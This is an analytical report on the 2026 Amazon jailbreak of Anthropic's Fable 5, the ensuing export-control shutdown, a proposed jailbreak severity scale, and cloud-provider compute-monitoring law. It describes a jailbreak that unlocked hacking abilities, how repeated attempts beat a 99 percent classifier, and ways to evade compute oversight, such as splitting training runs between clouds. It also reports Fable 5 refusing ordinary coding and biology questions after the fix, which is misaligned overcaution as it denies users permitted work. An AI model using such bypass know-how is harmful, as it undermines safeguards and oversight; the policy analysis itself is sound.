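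Some officials were already alarmed about Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

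*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the government acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. If these reports are right, Amazon's warning triggered a decision that parts of the government already wanted. That would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5, although Amazon's report concerned Fable 5.

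The order required Anthropic to get government approval before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. US rules treat giving a foreigner access inside the United States as an export, so the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
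|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners |
| 11 June | Jassy warns officials, and other companies begin to call |
| 12 June, daytime | More companies call, and officials ask Anthropic to withdraw the models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline for all users |
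| 14 to 16 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials in Washington without reaching agreement |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been publicly available for about three days before the shutdown and was then unavailable for nearly three weeks.

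### What the government and Anthropic dispute

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's version on 13 June, writing that a "highly credible trusted partner" had found the jailbreak and that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and officials then imposed the controls "reluctantly". Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes other officials, most of them unnamed, who were angrier and complained about Anthropic's attitude as well as its model.

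| Point in dispute | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Was Anthropic free to release Fable 5? | It failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity | The government explicitly approved the release |
| Did the government explain the threat? | Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to act | They gave only verbal evidence, and the order had no specific details |
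| How dangerous was the jailbreak? | It unlocked dangerous hacking abilities | Weaker public models could do the same |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Amodei would neither fix the problem nor withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |

Both sides may be partly right about the refusal. Anthropic clearly declined to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but it may not have refused to work on a fix. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The Decoder says the 90 minutes began after the written order, but Anthropic took until about 10 p.m. to shut the models off, so the earlier time fits better. If the source is right, Anthropic could only comply by withdrawing the models, because nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes.

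The evidence of approval is less clear than Anthropic's claim suggests. Another source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that the government "did not object", which is weaker than explicit approval. The executive order was dated 2 June, and The Decoder notes that Anthropic launched Fable 5 before the order's review process was in place. Anthropic could have gone through that process only by delaying the launch.

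Anthropic has more evidence about the danger itself. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report, and that even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, could write the exploit demonstration. If so, blocking Fable 5 did little to stop an attacker who wanted these particular results. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but the other developers could easily embarrass it if it were wrong about their models.

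Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the officials' reaction was "way out of line" with the researchers' findings. She thought the researchers had asked what people defending software would ordinarily ask. The Miami Herald's *Amazon CEO just made things uncomfortable for Anthropic* says she described the technique as a way to reach Mythos's broader abilities, but The Decoder reports that she denied it was a jailbreak.

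Anthropic itself chose Moussouris to read the report, but many other security specialists shared her view. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, reports that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. One signatory, Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode, pointed out that companies use the same models to repair their own software, so taking the models offline hurts defenders too.

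Despite these arguments, officials could reasonably ask whether a similar technique would unlock something worse. Amazon's researchers had found a gap within two days, and Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to contain much more dangerous abilities than the ones they reached. Anthropic said the researchers' technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. The Commerce Department had ordered the restrictions because of the safeguards, but Anthropic said the department's own AI testing centre had examined the versions from before and after the fix and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

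### Whether Amazon told Anthropic first

Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon "promptly notified" Anthropic of the jailbreak. They mention this before describing Jassy's White House call, and Roytburg cites reports that Amazon went to Anthropic first. But neither account gives a time, and Anthropic did not confirm the order of events in its statements. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the government's order. It evidently had Amazon's findings by then, but the government had not told it plainly that they were the reason for the order.

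Even if Amazon did tell Anthropic first, Anthropic had at most two days to reproduce the finding and respond, because Fable 5 came out on Tuesday and Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give the maker 90 days to fix it before they publish. Jassy was not publishing the finding, though, and a serious flaw might justify calling the government within hours. Wysopal thought the normal response to a jailbreak is to tell the company and let it patch the model.

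Jassy does not appear to have explained the warning publicly since. Amazon has said only that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that it does not share the details. According to Business Recorder's *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026), the company would not confirm that it had spoken to officials about Anthropic. Jassy's remarks about cybersecurity on a podcast in October were consistent with what he had reportedly told Bessent.

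### Why Amazon warned the government

The simplest explanation is that Amazon's researchers found something that worried them. Amazon runs computers for a great many businesses and public bodies, so a wave of AI-assisted attacks would reach its own customers. This gives it more reason to care about hacking than about most dangers to outsiders. Jassy was reportedly concerned about every developer's models, which suggests that he wasn't singling out Anthropic, though that detail comes from people familiar with Amazon.

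Amazon could have removed Fable 5 from Bedrock, but no account describes it doing so before the government acted. This is only weak evidence that Amazon didn't see an emergency, because removing it would not have stopped an attacker from using the model directly from Anthropic.

Amazon may also have been responding to a government request. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relays a Politico report in which a source familiar with Amazon's discussions said the government had asked for feedback on the new model. Amazon's statement about governments seeking its counsel is consistent with this account but doesn't confirm it. If officials did ask, keeping quiet about the jailbreak would have meant withholding information. Jassy's remark on the call could still have been unplanned, since officials may have asked Amazon's security staff earlier. But both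 accounts come from people close to Amazon and make it look less like an informer.

Protecting its government business also gave Amazon a strong incentive to report the jailbreak. If it had kept quiet and a criminal had then used the same jailbreak against a federal agency, Amazon would have had to explain to a major customer why it had known about the fault and continued to sell the model. A call to Bessent was an easy way to avoid that risk. Amazon had also shown in March that it did not want to quarrel with this administration on Anthropic's behalf. No published evidence shows that Jassy reasoned this way.

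One possible explanation for Amazon's warning is commercial rivalry. Roytburg quotes the cloud analyst David Linthicum as saying that Amazon "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases" because it sells competing models. Another analyst, Dion Hinchcliffe, thought Amazon was losing the AI race and had little to lose if the leader stumbled. Gizmodo's *Why Would Amazon’s CEO Try to Kneecap Anthropic by Tattling to Trump?* suggests that Amazon resented Anthropic's reported promise to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud, which came less than a month after Amazon had committed more money to Anthropic. It also notes that Amazon was selling AI agents that find and patch vulnerabilities, a field Anthropic was entering.

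However, Amazon had a lot to lose from such a scheme. Anthropic was worth $965 billion at its last funding round and was preparing to list its shares. If Amazon's stake was then close to the 14.6 percent it held at the listing, every 1 percent fall in Anthropic's value would have cost Amazon about $1.4 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's net income of $62.6 billion for the quarter that ended in June included $53.4 billion in gains, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. Amazon's cloud customers also lost access to Fable 5, according to an Amazon spokesperson. A few weeks of extra sales of Amazon's weaker models could hardly have justified these risks.

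Amazon's conduct also mostly fits a sincere warning. It had a specific finding, which it reportedly shared with Anthropic, and it later helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence. However, it has not shown publicly that it applied the same test to its own models. Amazon probably acted partly out of concern and partly because it did not want to be caught keeping a secret from the government. Rivalry may have made it less worried about the consequences for Anthropic.

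Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected export controls, but they think he almost certainly knew of the tension between Anthropic and the administration. He therefore took a significant risk with Anthropic's business, whatever his motive. Officials who already distrusted the company were likely to respond more harshly to a narrow technical finding than neutral officials would.

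### The new classifier and its costs

Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that in the few remaining cases the model might reveal some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

A 99 percent success rate is less protective than it sounds, because a determined attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts got through would be about 63 percent. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and repeated attempts would probably attract attention, since Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. The 99 percent figure also applies only to this technique, and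 people will find others.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company founded by Andrew Ng, who sits on Amazon's board, describes users complaining within days that Fable 5 restricted coding work and refused basic biology questions. Anthropic promised to better distinguish misuse from legitimate work. If Anthropic is right that the original jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers could already do, users faced these restrictions for very little extra safety.

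### The proposed severity scale

The dispute lasted so long partly because there was no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic is therefore drafting a scale with four criteria, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing members. It has not published scores for Amazon's finding, but they can be roughly estimated from public accounts.

| Criterion | What makes a jailbreak score high | How Amazon's finding might score |
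|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It gives users much more than existing tools do, including weaker AI models | Low, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Low. Anthropic describes a single kind of behaviour. |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes little effort | Uncertain |
| Discoverability | People can easily obtain the technique | Uncertain. Amazon's specialists needed two days at most. |

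Anthropic reportedly told officials that the jailbreak was "relatively simple". It meant to reassure them, since other models could do the same, but a simple technique can score higher for ease of use. The overall score depends on how the criteria are weighted, and Anthropic has not proposed weights. Still, on any sensible weighting, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new should not rank near the top just because it is easy.

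A less obvious weakness of the capability criterion is that it compares a jailbroken model with whatever else is available, so the same jailbreak will look milder once other developers release equally capable models. This comparison is reasonable when officials are deciding whether to withdraw one product. But if several developers release models with the same dangerous ability, each can say that its own jailbreak adds nothing to what is already available, and the criterion requires none of them to fix the problem they created together.

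Every company named as drafting the scale also builds or sells AI models, so each has a financial interest in low scores. Amazon has at least shown that it will report a fault in a model it sells. A government testing body or independent security researchers could check the scores, because a scale that only sellers apply will not persuade officials who already think a developer is dismissing the danger.

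Anthropic promised to begin preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one being used to cause devastating damage to banks or power grids, as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to submit possible jailbreaks, and said it would monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. If a company like Amazon finds another fault, it should at least be able to get a quick answer from Anthropic without contacting a cabinet secretary.

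### What Anthropic promised the government

Anthropic also offered the government more access to future models before their release. When a model significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, government testers will examine it and its safeguards with help from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and let them test its fixes. It also promised computing power for government research and help writing a common, voluntary standard for developers.

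Anthropic did not say who would decide whether a model is advanced enough to qualify. The government had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so more access won't prevent another shutdown unless officials raise objections before release.

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, doubts that release is the best time for such checks. She told Axios (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026) that companies' commercial incentives to launch would put pressure on testers to hurry. She suggested assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not they are about to be released. This would also catch models that are dangerous while still inside a company, because staff might misuse them or spies might steal them.

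Anthropic still wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but on 12 June it objected to how the government had used that power. It asked for a transparent and fair process, set out in law and based on technical facts. The shutdown also influenced what other developers could expect. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that OpenAI had to give the government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July.

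### Amazon and Anthropic after the shutdown

The companies' business relationship survived. Amazon stepped back from the negotiations with the government, and its employees joked that their company had "snitched", an engineer told Herrera and Nolan. By the end of June, Amazon was helping to draft the severity scale, and Fable 5 returned to its cloud soon after 1 July. Anthropic's long-term spending commitment to Amazon was still in place when it listed its shares in November. A real break would have been extremely expensive for both companies.

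The June episode illustrates the conflicts of interest that Anthropic warns its investors about. Anthropic issues non-voting shares to strategic partners, so Amazon cannot choose Anthropic's directors, but this did not stop Amazon from calling the Treasury.

### Reporting to government as a form of pressure

A report to the government removes the protection a developer gets from using several clouds. If Amazon had taken Fable 5 off Bedrock, customers could have moved to Google, Microsoft or Anthropic itself, but the export controls applied to all of them. A partner that believes a model is dangerous therefore has a strong reason to call officials, since it may have no other way to keep the model from the people it fears.

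The drawback of warning the government is that the partner cannot decide what happens next. Apple could stop pressing xAI once it was satisfied with the Grok app. After Amazon spoke to Bessent, officials could choose a worldwide shutdown even if Jassy wanted only a quick repair, and a technical fix did not guarantee when they would lift it.

The Miami Herald suggests that the episode gives large cloud companies a new form of leverage over developers. That seems right, but only when officials have the legal power to act and want to use it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the export-control letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Officials would also take less notice of a cloud company that repeatedly raised false alarms. Nor can a company count on staying anonymous, since the press had identified Amazon by Saturday 13 June, two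 days after Jassy's call.

Amazon's finding was well founded but narrow. Its researchers got Fable 5 to do something Anthropic had meant to block, and Anthropic fixed the fault. Telling the government was defensible, especially if officials had asked. Going to a cabinet secretary within two days is much harder to justify, because the published evidence shows little added danger and no one has shown that Anthropic had already ignored Amazon. The government was responsible for turning the finding into a shutdown, but Amazon should have foreseen some risk of that.

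Amazon's warning is also the clearest exception to the prediction that partners usually stay silent. It only partly contradicts the idea that they act when a problem touches their own interests, since Amazon was selling Fable 5 and its customers could have been victims of an attack. No report suggests that Amazon used its strongest commercial leverage by threatening Anthropic's computing power or future funding.

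### What developers can learn about sharing models

Giving partners less access would not have helped Anthropic here, because Amazon's researchers were testing a model that Anthropic had already released to the public. Any skilled customer could have found the same gap and sold the technique to criminals. Giving Amazon's researchers earlier access might have helped, because Anthropic could then have trained the new classifier before launch, when nobody depended on the model.

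Sharing a model early is safer if both companies have already agreed how to handle faults the partner finds. They could name the people to call, set a deadline for the developer's reply and use the severity scale to decide when they must tell the government. For a serious fault, the partner could warn officials and the developer at the same time, then forward the developer's response as soon as it arrives. Bessent would then have had Anthropic's comparison with weaker models when he first considered Amazon's findings.

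A developer should not try to stop partners from talking to the government, though it may be tempted to. A confidentiality clause that covered dangerous faults would keep officials from learning about them when they most needed to, and it would look terrible after an accident. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, told Nolan that the export controls could discourage AI laboratories from being open with the government. If a candid report often leads to a sudden shutdown, both developers and partners will have a reason to test less or write less down.

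Anthropic could also have prepared a smaller emergency response. It had no quick way to separate US citizens from foreign users, so it responded to an order about foreign users by cutting off everyone. But it already had classifiers that could pass risky requests to a weaker model. It could have temporarily widened them to cover all work on software vulnerabilities, which would have annoyed programmers but kept Fable 5 available for everything else. Officials might have rejected that offer in June, but a developer that can make such a change within an hour can propose an alternative to refusing the order or shutting the model down.

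## Proposals to make cloud providers responsible for checking developers

Amazon reported Claude Fable 5 to the government voluntarily, and another partner might not have. Some researchers and lawmakers therefore want a law requiring cloud providers to check the developers that rent their computers.

The idea belongs to older theory about gatekeepers, private firms that can prevent misconduct by refusing a service the wrongdoer needs. An accountant, for instance, can prevent a fraud by refusing to approve false accounts. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) examined when the law should penalise such firms for failing to step in.

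### When gatekeepers work and when they fail

Kraakman thought gatekeeping was likely to succeed when ordinary penalties cannot deter the wrongdoer, the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to act, the gatekeeper can stop the misconduct regardless of what other suppliers the wrongdoer might turn to, and the gatekeeper can detect it at a reasonable cost.

AI seems to meet the first two conditions, since a developer could cause more harm than it could pay for and its partners would bear little of that harm. The third is doubtful, because a developer that one cloud provider refuses can go to another unless the law binds every provider. Whether AI meets the fourth depends on what providers have to detect. They can easily tell that a customer is using 60,000 chips, but not whether it is building something dangerous.

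Gatekeepers can also become too close to their clients. In *Beware of the Watchdog*, Alzola (2017) notes that the main credit-rating agencies rated the energy company Enron's debt as safe enough for ordinary investors until four days before its bankruptcy. He suggests that companies tend to see their auditors as cooperative colleagues rather than "cops on the beat". The opposite failure is turning away too many clients. Alzola cites a US audit regulator's evidence that some small public companies found it harder to hire a big audit firm after the rules became stricter.

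A cloud provider could be too lenient with large customers and too strict with small ones. Amazon would be reluctant to offend a customer as large as Anthropic. An unknown start-up brings in little money, and serving it might lead to a fine, so refusing it would be the safe choice. Providers would then be strictest with the customers least able to train the most powerful models.

According to Alzola, Kraakman believed that the law must punish gatekeepers for failure instead of paying them for success, because outsiders can only tell afterwards that a gatekeeper failed. But penalties could make cloud providers more likely to refuse harmless customers, since nobody would fine them for doing so.

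### Four jobs for a cloud provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail what the law could require of companies that supply compute. It proposes applying these duties only to customers with enough computing power to train or run the most advanced models, which would exempt nearly all other customers.

| Role | What the provider does | How feasible it was in 2024 |
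|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects its data centres and networks, and the models on them, from theft and attack | Good enough against opportunistic criminals, but not against expert hackers with a state behind them |
| Record keeper | Keeps records of who used how much computing power | Highly feasible, since providers already keep most of these records |
| Verifier | Checks who the customer is, what kind of work it is doing and how much computation it uses | Probably feasible for very large jobs, but not for details of code or data |
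| Enforcer | Slows, limits or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules | Easy for a whole account, but not yet possible for one model without seeing the customer's code or data |

A cloud provider acting as a record keeper only stores information, which investigators can use after an accident to find out who built a model. A provider acting as a verifier compares what the developer says with how the machines are being used. Suppose developers must notify the government before any training run above a certain size, and one of them tells its provider that it will train several small models. The provider checks whether the pattern of use fits that claim. If it doesn't, the provider can ask for an explanation or alert the regulator. It could also withhold the machines until the developer proves it has notified the government.

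Heim and colleagues compare making cloud providers check developers with aviation law, which requires airlines to check passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some of them. They distinguish verification from enforcement. A provider that finds a violation might only report it, and a government might order a shutdown based on intelligence the provider never had.

A legal duty would change enforcement the most. Providers already keep records for their own purposes, but they have strong commercial reasons not to cut off a large developer. A provider acting under a legal order could at least tell the developer that it had no choice. If every provider had the same duty, none would lose the customer to a more lenient competitor.

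### What a provider can see without reading customer data

A provider knows from its billing records which chips a customer rented, how many, for how long and how they were connected. The customer can hardly falsify this. The provider can also measure the electricity the machines draw and the traffic between them, and often how heavily each chip is being used.

These measurements can reveal a large training run. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected such a run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with the chips exchanging data in characteristic patterns but communicating little with the internet. Six commercial providers told the researchers that they often collected this kind of information already to make their services run better.

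Software can learn to recognise such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite a test on data from more than 3,000 jobs, in which classifiers identified with 95 percent accuracy which of ten types of AI model a job involved. They warn that real data centres are more varied than the test and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are training runs it must report. A classifier that was wrong 5 percent of the time would find nine or ten of them, but it would also flag about 50 jobs that didn't need reporting. The provider would need to ask customers what they were doing before it reported anyone.

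A customer can disguise its work, for instance by deliberately using the chips inefficiently. The added expense may be enough to discourage this on a training run worth tens of millions of dollars, but a customer with a strong criminal or political motive might pay it.

A cloud provider cannot answer most safety questions from a customer's usage, even if the customer is honest. Usage does not show what data went into the model, whether the developer ran a particular safety test, or what the finished model can do. Bills and electricity readings would not have revealed Bing's strange conversations, Grok's images or the jailbreak of Fable 5, which could be found only by testing or using the models.

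"Confidential computing" might narrow this gap. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, have a protected area that can be used to verify a fact about a computing job without revealing the rest. A developer could then prove that it had run a required safety test while keeping its code secret. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated these methods for such checks in everyday use.

### Estimating the size of a training run

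The size of a run is much easier to check. A provider can estimate the total number of calculations, or operations, with a simple formula:

total operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of chips' top speed that a computing job achieves. Heim and colleagues give an example in which a customer rents 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. Their result implies a top speed of about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip.

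1. At top speed, the 60,000 chips together perform about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.
2. At 34 percent utilisation, they perform about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ per second.
3. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is about 10²⁶ operations.

That total is the level at which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report a training run.

The provider knows the number of chips and the time from its bills, but it must measure or assume the utilisation. If it assumed 100 percent, the total would be 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations, the most the customer could have done. The speed is also uncertain. Nvidia rates its fastest H100s at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for a common number format, which would raise the estimate to 1.6 × 10²⁶. Less precise formats are faster, and a bill doesn't show which format the customer used.

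An estimate like this can distinguish a very large run from an ordinary one, but it can't settle a dispute about a run close to the threshold. It also counts everything the customer did. Much of the total may have gone to serving users or to several smaller models, so the provider has to classify the work as well as measure it.

### Splitting a run between clouds

A developer could avoid the reporting threshold by training a model on one cloud for 45 days and then moving it to another for the remaining 45. Each provider would count only about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the threshold. Criminals similarly avoid bank reporting rules by splitting a large deposit into small ones.

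Heim and colleagues suggest that providers should also measure the rate of computation. In this example, each provider would see 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, a rate that would reach the threshold in 90 days, and either could ask what the customer was doing.

They also argue that splitting a training run across providers becomes impractical for the next generation of models. If a new model needs ten times the threshold amount of computation, its developer would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold with each, and few companies have enough chips. This is a good argument for models far above the threshold, but a developer whose run is only 50 percent over could stay below it by using two providers.

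Using several clouds is also normal. Anthropic does, so none of its suppliers can measure its total use, even though the company isn't hiding anything. Heim and colleagues propose that providers share information in a form that protects customers' privacy, though exchanges between competitors could break competition law. It would probably be simpler for each provider to report to a regulator, which could add up the figures. But the regulator would also need reports on usage below the threshold, which would make the privacy problem worse.

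### What lawmakers have tried

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that was the first detailed US attempt, and it dealt mainly with foreigners. It was meant to carry out two executive orders, one signed by President Trump in January 2021 and the other by President Biden in 2023. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), US cloud providers would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, they would also have had to make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and report certain transactions involving large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

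The proposal would have let the Commerce Secretary decide which models might be dangerous enough to report. A report would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, according to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology.

The internet infrastructure industry objected. i2Coalition (2024), a trade association, told the department that the proposal did not coherently define the services it covered and gave too little guidance on what an adequate identity check involves. The association wanted the department to support industry programmes against abuse first.

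Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A March 2025 copy of AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed but not enacted.

California went further because its bill also covered American customers. SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), another law firm, explained. At an illustrative $2 an hour for each chip, the run in the example would cost about $259 million. Most of the bill dealt with developers, but *SB 1047* also gave duties to anyone operating a computing cluster. When a customer used enough computing power to train such a model, the operator had to

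- find out who the customer was, how it was paying and what business purpose it had
- assess whether it intended to train a model the bill covered
- check again before each use if the customer came back
- record the IP addresses and times of access
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly all the machines training or running the customer's models.

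The bill required operators to be able to shut a customer down but did not say when they had to do so. The fines were also too small to influence a large provider. A first violation could cost an operator up to $50,000, and related violations up to $10 million in total. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average $11 billion a year, or about $10 million every eight hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

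California passed a narrower law, SB 53, a year later. The California Legislature's summary (2025) lists safety duties for large developers and a plan for a public computing cluster, but no duties for commercial cloud providers.

IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, a bill aimed at China that two members of Congress introduced in June 2026. The bill's sponsors say that US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips but do not adequately cover renting them. The bill would allow, but not require, cloud providers to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department.

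In November, the department itself acted on part of the problem by restricting Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips in data centres outside China (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The measure is an interim final rule (Haslam, 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*), which an agency can usually put into force before it has dealt with public comments. A provider can hardly obey such a rule without knowing who its customers are. But Chinese companies could still use Nvidia's chips in data centres in the United States (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*).

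| Measure | What it asks of cloud providers | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| US proposal on foreign customers, January 2024 | Verify identities and report certain large AI training runs | Not known to be final |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Check large customers at home and abroad, keep records and be able to shut them down | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | No duties in the legislature's summary | Law |
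| Cloud Security Act, June 2026 | Voluntary reports of suspected foreign misuse | Introduced, not known to have passed |
| US rule on remote access, November 2026 | Limit Chinese companies' use of AI chips overseas | Issued as an interim final rule |

*Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (The News International, 2026) reported on 8 December that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, would renew his call for the government to make cloud companies screen customers that develop AI and report suspicious behaviour. Microsoft also wanted Congress to create a power to pause the deployment of AI systems. A duty on all cloud companies would suit Microsoft, because competitors would bear the same costs and smaller ones would find them harder to afford. But it would also keep developers from moving to a more lenient cloud.

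Smith's plan, like most of the federal measures, is mainly about America's foreign rivals, but the developers in the episodes from 2019 to 2026 were all American. Heim and colleagues note that the emergency powers behind the 2024 proposal concern dealings with foreigners, and that checking American developers in the same way would probably require a new law from Congress.

### Privacy and state access to data

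Developers keep valuable secrets on rented computers, and their training data may include medical or financial records. Requiring cloud providers to check their customers could give the state a way to read this information. In March 2024, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised privacy concerns about SB 1047's identity checks (EFF, 2024). The bill's later text partly addressed these concerns by letting business customers give company contact details instead of information about a particular person.

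Lu examines the problem under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bans unreasonable searches by the government. The amendment does not normally limit a private company that searches its own service for its own reasons, but a company that searches mainly to help the government can count as the government's agent. In many such cases about images of child abuse, courts have generally accepted voluntary scanning by companies such as Google, even though the law requires the companies to report what they find.

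A law that made Amazon inspect customers' training data would be different, because Amazon tells customers it doesn't do that. Lu thinks customers who encrypt their data can reasonably expect it to stay private. Usage figures have much weaker protection. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that people can't reasonably expect the phone numbers they dial to stay private, since the phone company records them for its own business. Lu expects courts to treat records of rented computing power the same way.

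Automated checks can also make it unclear whether officials need a warrant. If software flags a training run and nobody at the provider reviews it, officials who then examine the underlying data may learn more than the provider did. In similar cases about flagged files, two federal appeals courts have required a warrant and two have not.

The First Amendment protects companies from having to say things against their will. Courts usually allow laws that require companies to disclose plain facts, such as the length of a training run. But requiring providers to judge whether a model could help criminals would force them to give an opinion about something they cannot see. Lu thinks that requiring providers to build a way around their own encryption would probably be unconstitutional. The same issue arose in 2016, when the FBI demanded that Apple write software to unlock an attacker's iPhone.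 The FBI got into the phone by other means before the courts fully settled the question.

Her remedy is to limit reports to objective usage figures and payment details. She admits that the facts that are easiest to collect lawfully may be poor indicators of danger, since a model's size does not determine whether it is harmful.

The Commerce Department's proposal reduced the constitutional risk by requiring a report only when the provider knew about the training run, but that condition gives providers a reason not to find out. It would be better to require them to measure how much computation each very large customer uses. They already have the figures, and counting operations does not involve reading anyone's data.

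Foreign customers may still distrust an American provider that reports to Washington. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. They suggest that providers could report a customer in an allied country to that country's government, which might share some information with the United States.

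### Providers that own part of a developer or compete with it

Auditors normally may not own shares in the companies they audit, but Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic and also compete with it. Heim and colleagues warn that companies with such close ties have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", since both benefit from fast development.

A provider that competes with the developer might instead be too strict. Google could question a rival's training run, withhold chips while it waited for answers and gain time for its own model. It would learn little new about the size of the run, because it already knows how many chips it rents out. But if it had to ask about a customer's purpose, it could learn of plans that the developer would prefer to hide.

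Heim and colleagues propose spot checks on providers, protection for whistleblowers, licences that a dishonest provider could lose, and a public register of advanced chips that would make machines harder to hide. They also suggest using competition law to limit the partnerships where the incentives to collude are strongest.

These measures should work better for ensuring accurate records than for ensuring impartial decisions. A provider would find it hard to hide a large training run, because the rental payments appear in both its own and the developer's accounts, which auditors examine. It could much more easily decide, out of self-interest, that a partner's unusual activity was not suspicious. The law should therefore set the level of usage that triggers a report and let a regulator decide how to respond. The provider would still have a conflict of interest, but fewer chances to act on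 it.

### Too much power for a few companies

Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, studies laws that make large firms police other businesses, and warns that badly designed ones could create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". A developer can normally appeal to a court if a government agency refuses it, but if its cloud provider refuses it, the developer may have only a contract that the provider wrote to rely on.

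New duties could also strengthen the largest providers, since small ones would struggle to pay for the staff and software needed to comply. Heim and colleagues answer that their plan covers only the largest customers, which few small providers could serve anyway. They also want a way for developers to appeal. Both safeguards depend on the threshold for coverage, which officials would have to revise as better methods make powerful models cheaper to train. Lowering it would bring many more customers and providers under the rules.

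### Developers that own their data centres

Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centres, and xAI's parent company, SpaceX, also owns computers. An outside provider therefore cannot cut off either developer's access to computing power.

SB 1047 would have placed duties on cluster operators only when a "customer" used the machines. A developer training in its own data centre would have faced the bill's other rules but no check by a separate company. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use. Because the company would then be reporting on itself, they suggest that regulators may have to inspect such data centres directly.

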